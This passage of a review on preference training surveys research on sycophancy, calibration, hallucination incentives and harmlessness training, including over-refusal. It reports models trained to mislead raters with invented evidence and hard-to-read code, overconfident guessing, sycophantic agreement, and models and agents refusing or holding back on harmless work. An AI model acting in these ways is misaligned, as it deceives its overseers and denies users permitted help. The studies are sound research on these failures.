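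Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets were fine-tuning datasets. Preference data scored about the same as fine-tuning data on average, or higher for Olmo 3, but the models had seen 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. For all three models, the chosen answers in the preference pairs scored higher than the rejected ones, so the preference data did push towards agreement.

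These results weaken the claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, but they do not rule out human preferences as a cause. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had been through preference training, so a new model could learn their sycophancy by imitation, as OpenAI believes happened with its goblins. The three models are also small, and their developers used DPO or a related method on curated data, which is quite different from rewarding a model for its users' approval.

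Different kinds of sycophancy may also appear at different stages of training. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites two relevant studies. In one, a model began to follow a user's suggested answer within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. In the other, pretrained models seldom gave up a correct answer when a user simply questioned it, but models with further training did so more often. Users in SycEval argue and cite evidence, which may explain why the pretrained models in the table gave in so often.

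Even the early evidence of sycophancy in pretrained models is disputed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that a 2023 study reported it, but another researcher did not reproduce the result in OpenAI's pretrained models.

### Current rates and remedies

Commercial models now differ widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported testing 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement. The newest models included Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which their developers have since replaced. Rates of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. On average, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of those from users who seemed open to it.

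A chatbot tends to agree more when it has more information about its user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. The users and their profiles were synthetic, so these figures measure how sensitive the models are to profiles, not how often real users receive such answers. The researchers suggest withholding or rewording profiles when a question calls for correction, but they did not test this.

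Low rates are possible, then, though the study doesn't show which training methods produced them. In an experiment on one remedy, Sharma and colleagues made Claude 2's reward model less sycophantic by adding a request for truthful answers to the start of each conversation it scored. Best-of-N sampling consistently chose less sycophantic answers with this version than with the ordinary one.

In another test, researchers told a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 answers for each of the hardest misconceptions, and used a reward model to select one. About 75% of the answers selected by Claude 2's reward model were still sycophantic. An ideal judge that always preferred truthful answers would have reduced this to about 25%, so the reward model often selected a sycophantic answer when a truthful one was available.

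Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't eliminate sycophancy by itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rubrics for 20 values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The prompt didn't mention sycophancy, but the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on each rubric, and again on a rubric that favoured the opposite value.

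After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the first set of rubrics and 36.9% with the second. This gap was small, but it had grown steadily from 0.3 points at step 10, and the first set produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values. The researchers had chosen these values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it.

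Researchers can also change a finished model's behaviour without retraining it. Yang and colleagues shifted their three models' activations away from the sycophantic direction while the models answered 20 questions based on mistaken beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 100, Olmo 3's sycophancy fell from 27 to 16, and the answers remained coherent. The reductions for the other two models, 5 and 6 points, were too small to distinguish from chance with so few questions.

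Yang and colleagues recommend tackling sycophancy throughout training, starting with how developers choose and supplement the data for pretraining and fine-tuning. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend rebalancing preference data so that the pressure to agree isn't concentrated where users need correction. Neither team trained a model to test its recommendation. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI mainly changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users in an A/B test like the model.

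## Confidence, guessing and convincing errors

A chatbot can be wrong even when the user has not suggested an answer it could agree with, as when someone just asks for the capital of Australia. Rewards can affect how certain the model sounds, how often it guesses and how easily people notice its mistakes.

### Confidence before and after preference training

A language model, like a reward model, is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers either take the probability the model gives an answer as its confidence or ask the model to state a figure. They usually summarise the results as the expected calibration error, where zero is a perfect result. To compute it, they sort answers into bands by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

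OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the calibration error was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after PPO. The difference reflects all of the post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of human preferences.

A loss of calibration is unsurprising because pretraining and policy optimisation have different targets. If a continuation occurs 70% of the time, the pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 70%. Policy optimisation instead favours whatever scores highest. Suppose a model gives option A a probability of 70% and option B 30%, matching how often each is right. If A scores 0.405 higher than B, the same lead as in the Sydney example, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 picks A 99% of the time, although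 A is still right only 70% of the time. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes overconfidence to this kind of concentration, which it calls preference collapse.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version that had also been through DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers further trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already been through GRPO, using three methods on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning produced an average calibration error of only 0.034. More reinforcement learning also narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but only because accuracy rose.

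*BaseCal* (2026) cites evidence of overconfidence after instruction tuning as well as after RLHF, so supervised fine-tuning isn't always harmless to calibration. The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it.

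### Reward models that favour stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) directly tested whether reward models encourage overconfidence. They took answers from RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each, either from 7 to 10 or from 0 to 3. When two copies of the same answer differed only in their confidence scores, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher score, even when the answer was bad. When the worse of two answers had the high confidence score and the better one had the low score, the models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without the scores.

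Similarly, when asked to rate their confidence from 0 to 10, models trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave high numbers, while the versions with only supervised fine-tuning used more of the scale.

The effect on calibration error is less clear. Ordinary PPO lowered the error in 9 of 12 comparisons for Leng and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although they describe it as making calibration worse. Better accuracy probably explains much of the reduction. On school mathematics with written reasoning, the model's accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.26. The error fell by nearly as much as accuracy rose, as it would if the model had claimed almost complete confidence both before and after training. For a Mistral model that answered directly, PPO raised the error in five of six tests, though only slightly.

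The researchers also tried two remedies. One trains the reward model further on copies of answers with different confidence scores, so that it learns to prefer high confidence in good answers and low confidence in bad ones. The other changes the reward during PPO:

adjusted reward = score + 2 × (score − running average) × (confidence − 0.5).

The score here excludes the confidence statement, and confidence runs from 0 to 1. If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores 1 point above the running average gains 0.8, and an answer 1 point below loses 0.8. On a test of common-sense questions, this method reduced the Llama model's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.05 with almost no change in accuracy. Neither remedy requires the correct answers, which saves the work of collecting them, but if the reward model scores a false answer highly, both will train the policy to be confident in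 it.

### When guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines why models produce hallucinations (plausible falsehoods) and why later training doesn't remove them. They first consider pretraining, and prove that a calibrated model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate at judging whether a statement is valid. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no mistakes.

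A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but it would then no longer match the probabilities of the text it learned from. Some loss of calibration after pretraining can therefore result from greater honesty. The kind of miscalibration that harms users is overconfidence in the answers the model does give.

The second part concerns benchmarks. Suppose a model's best guess at an obscure birthday has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, guessing earns 0.3 on average and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing pays whenever there is any chance of being right. Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. If p is the probability of being right, a guess earns on average

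p − (1 − p) × L.

This is greater than zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Average score of a guess, 30% likely to be right | Average score of a guess, 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any above 0% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −6.0 | −1.0 |

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on how much harm the mistake can do, and an invented court citation or a wrong drug dose can do more harm than a wrong birthday. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". They recommend adding penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks and stating those penalties in the question.

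Neither part of the argument depends on human preferences. The second part applies most directly to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a correct answer often earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF and DPO among the methods that have reduced conspiracy theories and common misconceptions in model output.

The same reasoning applies to preference training if the reward model's scores replace the benchmark's. Let r, w and k be its average scores for right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", with r above w. Guessing then scores higher on average than "I don't know" when the chance of being right exceeds (k − w)/(r − w). With invented scores of 2, 0.5 and 0.8, the threshold is 20%. If wrong answers average 1 instead because raters often miss the errors, guessing always scores higher. Kalai and colleagues did not measure such scores, but reward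 models tend to penalise hedging, which would lower the threshold.

In a later *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave 4,326 factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the reward for abstaining, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models.

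Telling the models the stakes did not by itself make them cautious enough. At thresholds equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by never answering. Kalai and colleagues also compare two older OpenAI models on the same questions. o4-mini had slightly higher plain accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer mistakes.

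### Errors that raters approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether policy optimisation makes a model's errors harder for raters to spot. On QuALITY, a reading benchmark, the model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. On APPS, a programming benchmark, it wrote code to solve a problem. Both benchmarks have reliable solutions or checks, so the researchers could compare the raters' verdicts with the truth.

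The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO. For the reading questions, they used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for code, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. Raters in a pilot study had relied on such simple tests.

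The final raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 engineering and computer science students. The readers had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had written an answer.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
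|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose although the models became hardly any more accurate. In the first case, the raters ended up wrong more than half the time. They spent as much time on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, or slightly more, so carelessness doesn't explain this.

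The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. The untrained model sometimes argued for one choice at first and the other by the end, which is easy to catch. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its faulty programs often passed all the tests raters devised. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the rewards caused the problem rather than PPO.

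The set-up was unusual in ways that may have enlarged the effect. The models were small and improved little at the tasks, which left persuasion as an easier way to earn reward. In the reading task, the model had to defend one of two answers rather than abstain, and the wrong answer was the one that had fooled the most people. The raters had little time and judged only whether answers were correct. The programming reward was also a crude substitute for a reward model, although its correlation with raters' verdicts (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63).

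These objections are weakest for the Chatbot Arena result, because developers do train on such votes. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary preference data can make errors more convincing, but a poor guide to how often this happens in a large commercial model.

### Rewards for truth and stated uncertainty

Preference training can also make models more truthful. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids tempting falsehoods, such as the saying that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the pretrained GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, but improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI did not check whether the RLHF data contained the test questions. If it did, the gain could be inflated. The same training also made GPT-4 worse at indicating how likely it was to be right.

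Developers can also reward accurate statements of confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the formula

reward = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.20. If the chance is p, stating it honestly earns p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

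The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so the model would often lack information.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Average calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
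| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The ordinary reward, which used no human preferences, improved calibration on the training task but worsened it elsewhere. The combined reward improved calibration in both cases, though its error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large.

This approach needs answers that a program can check, and it is also harder to use on long texts. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) argues that GRPO gives a weak training signal for long texts because each sampled answer makes different claims, and those differences obscure any difference in calibration. It instead builds preference pairs by correcting the confidence attached to individual claims. Training on these pairs lowers confidence in false claims and raises it in true ones, so preference training does not inherently cause the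 damage seen with ordinary pairs. *CALIBER* (2026) trains models to state their confidence before and after reasoning. It adds the reward for the earlier estimate in a second stage because using all the rewards from the start made training difficult.

### Error and abstention rates in 2026

Laboratories now publish some results that count abstentions separately. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model, without web search, got 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions right, was unsure about 12.9%, and got the remaining 27% wrong. Anthropic's main measure subtracts wrong answers from right ones, a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, which gives a net score of about 33.

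In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, so fewer than half of the additional answers were right, but it would still rank higher on accuracy alone. Claude Fable 5 had a similar result on AA-Omniscience, an outside test. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, it ranked first for accuracy but 15th on a measure of how often models answer wrongly instead of declining or admitting ignorance.

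OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 12.2%, according to The Next Web (2026). These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's 27%, which comes from questions chosen to be hard. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Successive models can differ in pretraining as well as later training, so none of these changes can be attributed to preference training alone.

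A low error rate is also weak evidence that a model signals when it is unsure. In July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure about.

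## Whether preference training reduces harmful outputs

Preference training can make a model much less likely to help with harmful requests if the comparisons favour refusing them. Comparisons that reward only helpfulness can make the model more likely to do so. Models trained to refuse harmful requests usually also refuse some harmless ones, which is called over-refusal.

### The same models at each stage of training

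In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) trained eight open pretrained models with 7 to 12 billion parameters in the same way. They first trained the models to imitate answers to about 52,000 general instructions, then used preference training on a safety dataset of about 27,000 examples in which the safe answer was preferred. They tested each version on harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless requests with alarming words from OR-Bench. An AI judge also rated the helpfulness of answers to ordinary instructions on a scale of 1 to 5. The table averages the results for the eight models.

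| Version | Unsafe answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 29% | 7% | 3.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40% | 2% | 4.3 |
| Then DPO | 5% | 32% | 3.9 |
| Then IPO | 26% | 4% | 4.3 |
| Then Suan | 12% | 4% | 4.4 |

DPO reduced unsafe answers in every model. Each DPO model started from the fine-tuned version in the row above, so preference training caused the drop. It also made every model refuse more harmless requests, from 11% of them for Gemma to 45% for Mistral. When a user asked how to make a "harmless virtual virus for educational purposes", the Mistral model replied that doing so was against the law.

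Supervised fine-tuning made the models less safe. The pretrained models produced harmful outputs less often, but they often failed to give a useful answer to any kind of prompt, so their lower rate doesn't show that they were cautious.

The last two rows suggest that how much a model loses in becoming safer depends on the method. IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers in a pair, improved safety only modestly here. Suan, the researchers' own method, pushes the model less once it clearly prefers the safe answer, and keeps the probabilities of both answers near those of the reference model. The comparison favours Suan somewhat, since the researchers tuned its settings but used published defaults for the other methods. They also did not test requests worded to get around safety training.

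### Toxicity and evasion in the first assistants

Whether InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 depended on the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues had 175-billion-parameter versions of both models continue 1,729 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test of abusive language. When the prompt also asked for a safe and respectful continuation, InstructGPT's output was less toxic than GPT-3's, according to both human raters and an automatic toxicity score. Without that request, the two models' outputs were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's.

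Training made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones. That fits with raters having been told to put helpfulness first. The version trained only with supervised fine-tuning was the least toxic, but raters liked its continuations least, and Ouyang and colleagues thought it might be producing very short or broken text.

Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted in Anthropic's comparisons. A reward model trained only on comparisons for one did significantly worse than chance on the other. Reward models trained on a mixture learned both, and larger ones were less sensitive to the mixture's proportions, perhaps because they could better separate harmful requests from reasonable ones.

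The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness reappeared during reinforcement learning. Many of Anthropic's early policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model can earn a high harmlessness score by recognising and refusing a risky request, which is easier than writing the good answer needed for a high helpfulness score. The policy therefore over-optimised harmlessness while it still had plenty to learn about being helpful. The raters' data also contained few examples of responses better than a refusal, such as explaining what was wrong with the request. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

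### Separate scores for help and harm

Meta trained Llama 2 Chat, released in 2023, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. It used the safety score for prompts it had marked as risky and for answers that scored very low on safety, and the helpfulness score for everything else.

*Safe RLHF* (2023) instead treats harm as a limit that the policy must respect. Raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so they never have to weigh one against the other. The helpfulness labels train a reward model r, and the harmlessness labels train a cost model c, which gives more harmful answers a higher number. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) states the objective as

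maximise: average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to: average c(x, y) ≤ d,

where d is the highest average cost the developer will accept. To solve this, the training program turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. In the form given in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), leaving aside the KL penalty, the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − λ × (c(x, y) − d).

The program alternates between updating the policy and updating λ, which rises when the average cost is above the limit d and falls when it is below. Suppose d is 0, a dangerous answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1.5, and a cautious answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −0.5. If each answer's score is its reward minus λ times its cost, the dangerous answer scores higher at λ = 0.2 (1.7 to 1.1) but lower at λ = 1 (0.5 to 1.5), and the order changes at λ = 0.5. The program finds such a value automatically,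 so the developer doesn't have to guess a weight in advance.

However, the limit applies only to the average. If 1% of answers have a cost of 20 and the rest have a cost of −0.25, the average is about −0.05 and the policy meets the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets this limit, and proposes a version that meets it with a chosen probability.

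SafeDPO adapts the idea to DPO. In Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests, it reduced unsafe answers to 5%, like ordinary DPO, and refused 21% of harmless requests. But helpfulness fell to 3.2, close to that of the pretrained models, so some of its apparent safety may come from unhelpful answers.

### Written principles and AI judges

All these methods rely on people to label harm. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced those labels with judgements from a model that applied 16 short written principles. It still used human comparisons for helpfulness.

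The process starts with a model trained only to be helpful. It answers a request designed to provoke a harmful answer, criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. In one example, the model first recommends an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, then criticises this as an invasion of the neighbour's privacy, and finally advises against it. The researchers collected four rounds of revision for each of about 183,000 requests. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers.

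The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful request, and a second model chose between them. Under one principle, it had to pick the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say. The second model's probabilities served as labels, so a 70% preference counted for less than a 95% one. A reward model learned from these comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness, and reinforcement learning followed as usual.

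When the judge wrote out its reasoning first, it assigned probabilities near 0% or 100% to every verdict, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme answers. The researchers got better results by limiting those probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A 60% label produces the same small score gap as the 60% majority in the Sydney example.

Crowd workers compared versions of the models from many points in training, and the researchers used these comparisons to plot harmlessness against helpfulness. In the models trained on human feedback, gains in one came with losses in the other. At a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful. On a separate scale of absolute harm, the helpful-only model became more harmful as training went on, while the constitutional models and the model trained on human harm labels became less harmful.

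A change in the crowd workers' instructions probably widened the constitutional models' lead. In these tests, workers had to prefer refusals that included an explanation to evasive ones when both were equally harmless. The human-feedback model was trained on older labels, which probably favoured evasive responses.

The constitutional models could also be over-optimised, and after too much training they became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most replies to provocative prompts. Using more principles did not make the revised answers score better on harmlessness, but rewording the principles to discourage accusatory answers seemed to help.

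### Turning rule checks into a reward

A principle that asks for the less harmful answer leaves the judge to decide what harm is. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a more specific method from OpenAI. It breaks a policy into statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". For each type of request, rules set out which combinations are ideal, less good or unacceptable. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the program computes

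total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + … + wₙφₙ,

where each φ is a probability from the grader and each w is its weight. To find the weights, the researchers generated answers of known quality. For every pair in which answer A should rank above answer B, the loss is

max(0, 1 + total(B) − total(A)),

which reaches zero once A leads by at least 1.

In this invented example, the model should refuse the user's request. The weights are 1 for refusing, −2 for criticising the user and −2 for supplying the forbidden content.

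| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Criticises | Supplies content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief refusal | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| Lecture | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Full compliance | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.2 |

The helpfulness score alone would rank these answers in reverse order. Adding the rules corrects the order, but the lecture scores only 0.7 higher than full compliance. That pair still has a loss of 0.3, so fitting would keep adjusting the weights.

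Mu and colleagues compared three models of about GPT-4's size. One was trained only on helpfulness data, one was also trained on human safety labels, and one used the rules. In the human evaluation, researchers judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The last column shows results on real users' unsafe prompts from the WildChat collection, scored by Meta's Llama Guard 2 classifier.

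| Training | Unsafe answers, human evaluation | Harmless requests refused, human evaluation | Unsafe answers, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% |
| With human safety labels | 0% | 15.3% | 1.2% |
| With rules | 2.7% | 3.0% | 4.8% |

The model trained with the human labels was the safest, but it also over-refused the most. These labels made up only about 1% of the reward model's data, so a small amount of safety data can change behaviour a great deal. In the first run with these labels, the model refused every harmless request in the evaluation because the raters had supplied too few examples of low-rated refusals. The figures above come from a later run, after the researchers fixed the data.

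Vague instructions to raters can cause subtle faults. For example, some raters favoured answers about self-harm that gave an American hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. With a rule-based method, a developer can correct such a fault by editing a statement instead of collecting new labels. Tuning the grader took only 518 human-labelled answers. The method does need a capable grader, because weaker ones led to more over-refusal. The largest grader judged the statements correctly 94% of the time and the smallest 44%.

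Reinforcement learning on helpfulness alone made OpenAI's model somewhat safer, although the data contained no unsafe requests. Mu and colleagues suspect that this training encouraged politeness in general. Anthropic's helpful-only model had become more harmful, so the side effects of helpfulness training evidently depend on the data.

### Training a model to reason about the policy

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI researchers introduced for reasoning models, teaches a model the safety policy itself. As Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) describe it in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, a strong reasoning model receives a request with the relevant part of the policy and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A reward model filters the results. The developer then removes the policy text and fine-tunes a model on the request, the reasoning and the answer, so it learns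 to apply the policy without seeing it. Reinforcement learning often follows. The model therefore learns mostly by imitation, and nobody has to compare two answers.

Pathmanathan and Huang used seven teacher models to train six smaller models in this way. The smaller models still gave unsafe answers to some harmful requests, but when the researchers drew eight answers to each of these requests, the models answered many of them safely more than half the time. The unsafe answers also left the trained model in an internal state closer to the original model's, which suggests that some of the old behaviour had survived.

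Using this similarity, the researchers kept whichever of eight answers was least like the original model's. This reduced the rate of unsafe answers by 28% to 35% on average across three tests, but scores fell by 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. The same Llama Guard model filtered the training data and judged the results, so the trained models may have learned to produce answers that Llama Guard in particular rates as safe.

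*Beyond SFT* (2025) found that the gains from training models to imitate safe reasoning depend heavily on the dataset and the model, and that this training frequently weakens performance on hard science and mathematics questions.

Developers now combine several of these approaches. OpenAI uses a mixture of rewards for ChatGPT, and Anthropic uses both a constitution and paid raters.

### Refusals of harmless requests in 2026

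Over-refusal tests use harmless requests that look dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" from XSTest, published in 2023. The over-refusal rate is the share of these requests that a model declines. A model that answers everything would score perfectly, so the rate means little without a matching test on harmful requests.

For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent 7,664 prompts from ten public collections to six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two AI judges from other companies agreed. The models did so well on the older over-refusal tests that they had little room left to improve. Jordan then sent every refused prompt four more times, except the openly harmful ones. Depending on the model, between 9 and 144 prompts were refused on some attempts but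 not on others, so a single attempt can be misleading about how a model responds to a request.

Models still differ widely in how often they refuse questions about biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave a range of models the same research prompts in May, from benign to potentially dangerous. Amazon's Nova Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B each refused 0.6% of them, while Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9%. Three models refused more than half of the prompts that the researchers wrote as legitimate requests. A very low refusal rate isn't a good result either, since some of the prompts could serve harmful ends.

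Agents act on a user's behalf as well as answering questions, so they have to decide whether to carry out a step or hold back. In *SteerBench-Work* (2026), models held back in 28.1% of the cases where they should have gone ahead, and went ahead in 1.0% of the cases where they should have held back. The two kinds of case were almost equally common, but about twice as many scenarios were designed to provoke needless caution as to provoke recklessness, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in difficulty.

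### What a published safety rate measures

None of these commercial figures isolates the effect of preference training, because developers also filter pretraining data, write safety instructions into system prompts and run separate classifiers that block conversations. When a classifier blocks a request, retraining the model would not change the result. Jordan recorded these blocks separately from the models' own refusals.

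Cherednichenko and Klypa's tests best isolate the effect of preference training because they compare the same model before and after it. Mu and colleagues measure the combined effect of all the safety data, since their models also imitated ideal safe answers during supervised fine-tuning. Neither experiment shows how much preference training contributes to the safety of a current commercial model with many other safeguards.

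The measured rate of unsafe answers also depends on the classifier. OpenAI's classifier flagged 30.7% of the helpful-only model's answers to the WildChat prompts as unsafe, while Llama Guard 2 flagged 14.3%. Both rated the same one of the three models safest, so that result is more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

Later training can undo some of the safety gained from preference training. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compared models before and after further training on other tasks. Supervised fine-tuning made them significantly more harmful, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards had a negligible effect. So a developer who adapts a model to a new purpose can't assume that its earlier safety test results still hold.

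Adversarial prompts can also weaken safety behaviour. Cherednichenko and Klypa note that open models remain highly vulnerable to them even after training with published safety methods. The 5% rate of unsafe answers after DPO applies to plainly worded requests, and a determined user would get unsafe answers more often.

### Who decides what is harmful

Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, argue that the word "harmless" hides choices that people disagree about. They criticise Anthropic's early decision to let raters interpret the word as they saw fit. Raters judge isolated pieces of text, although many harms depend on where and how people use a system. Raters also have a reason to guess what their mostly Western employers want. Refusals can also do harm, as when a model won't tell a story about a trans person and so implies that the subject is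 improper. The critics think that choosing what to refuse without involving users risks paternalism and cultural imposition.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that every assistant follows some set of principles, even if nobody has written them down. A list of 16 principles, which anyone can read, is easier to criticise than tens of thousands of labels whose combined effect no one can summarise. Specific rules are easier still to criticise, because a critic can dispute a written rule about which requests deserve a refusal without first inferring it from the model's behaviour.

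This answers the charge of concealment well, but it doesn't settle who should write the rules. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues chose their principles in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way and wanted a wider group to redo them. Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on a policy, and did not address how they reached that agreement.

Published rules also don't guarantee that a model follows them, since graders make mistakes and training is imperfect. Users can't rely on the model to tell them which rule it applied, either. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues point out that a model's explanation for a refusal is itself a product of training and may not give the real cause.

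## Whether preference training reduces biased outputs

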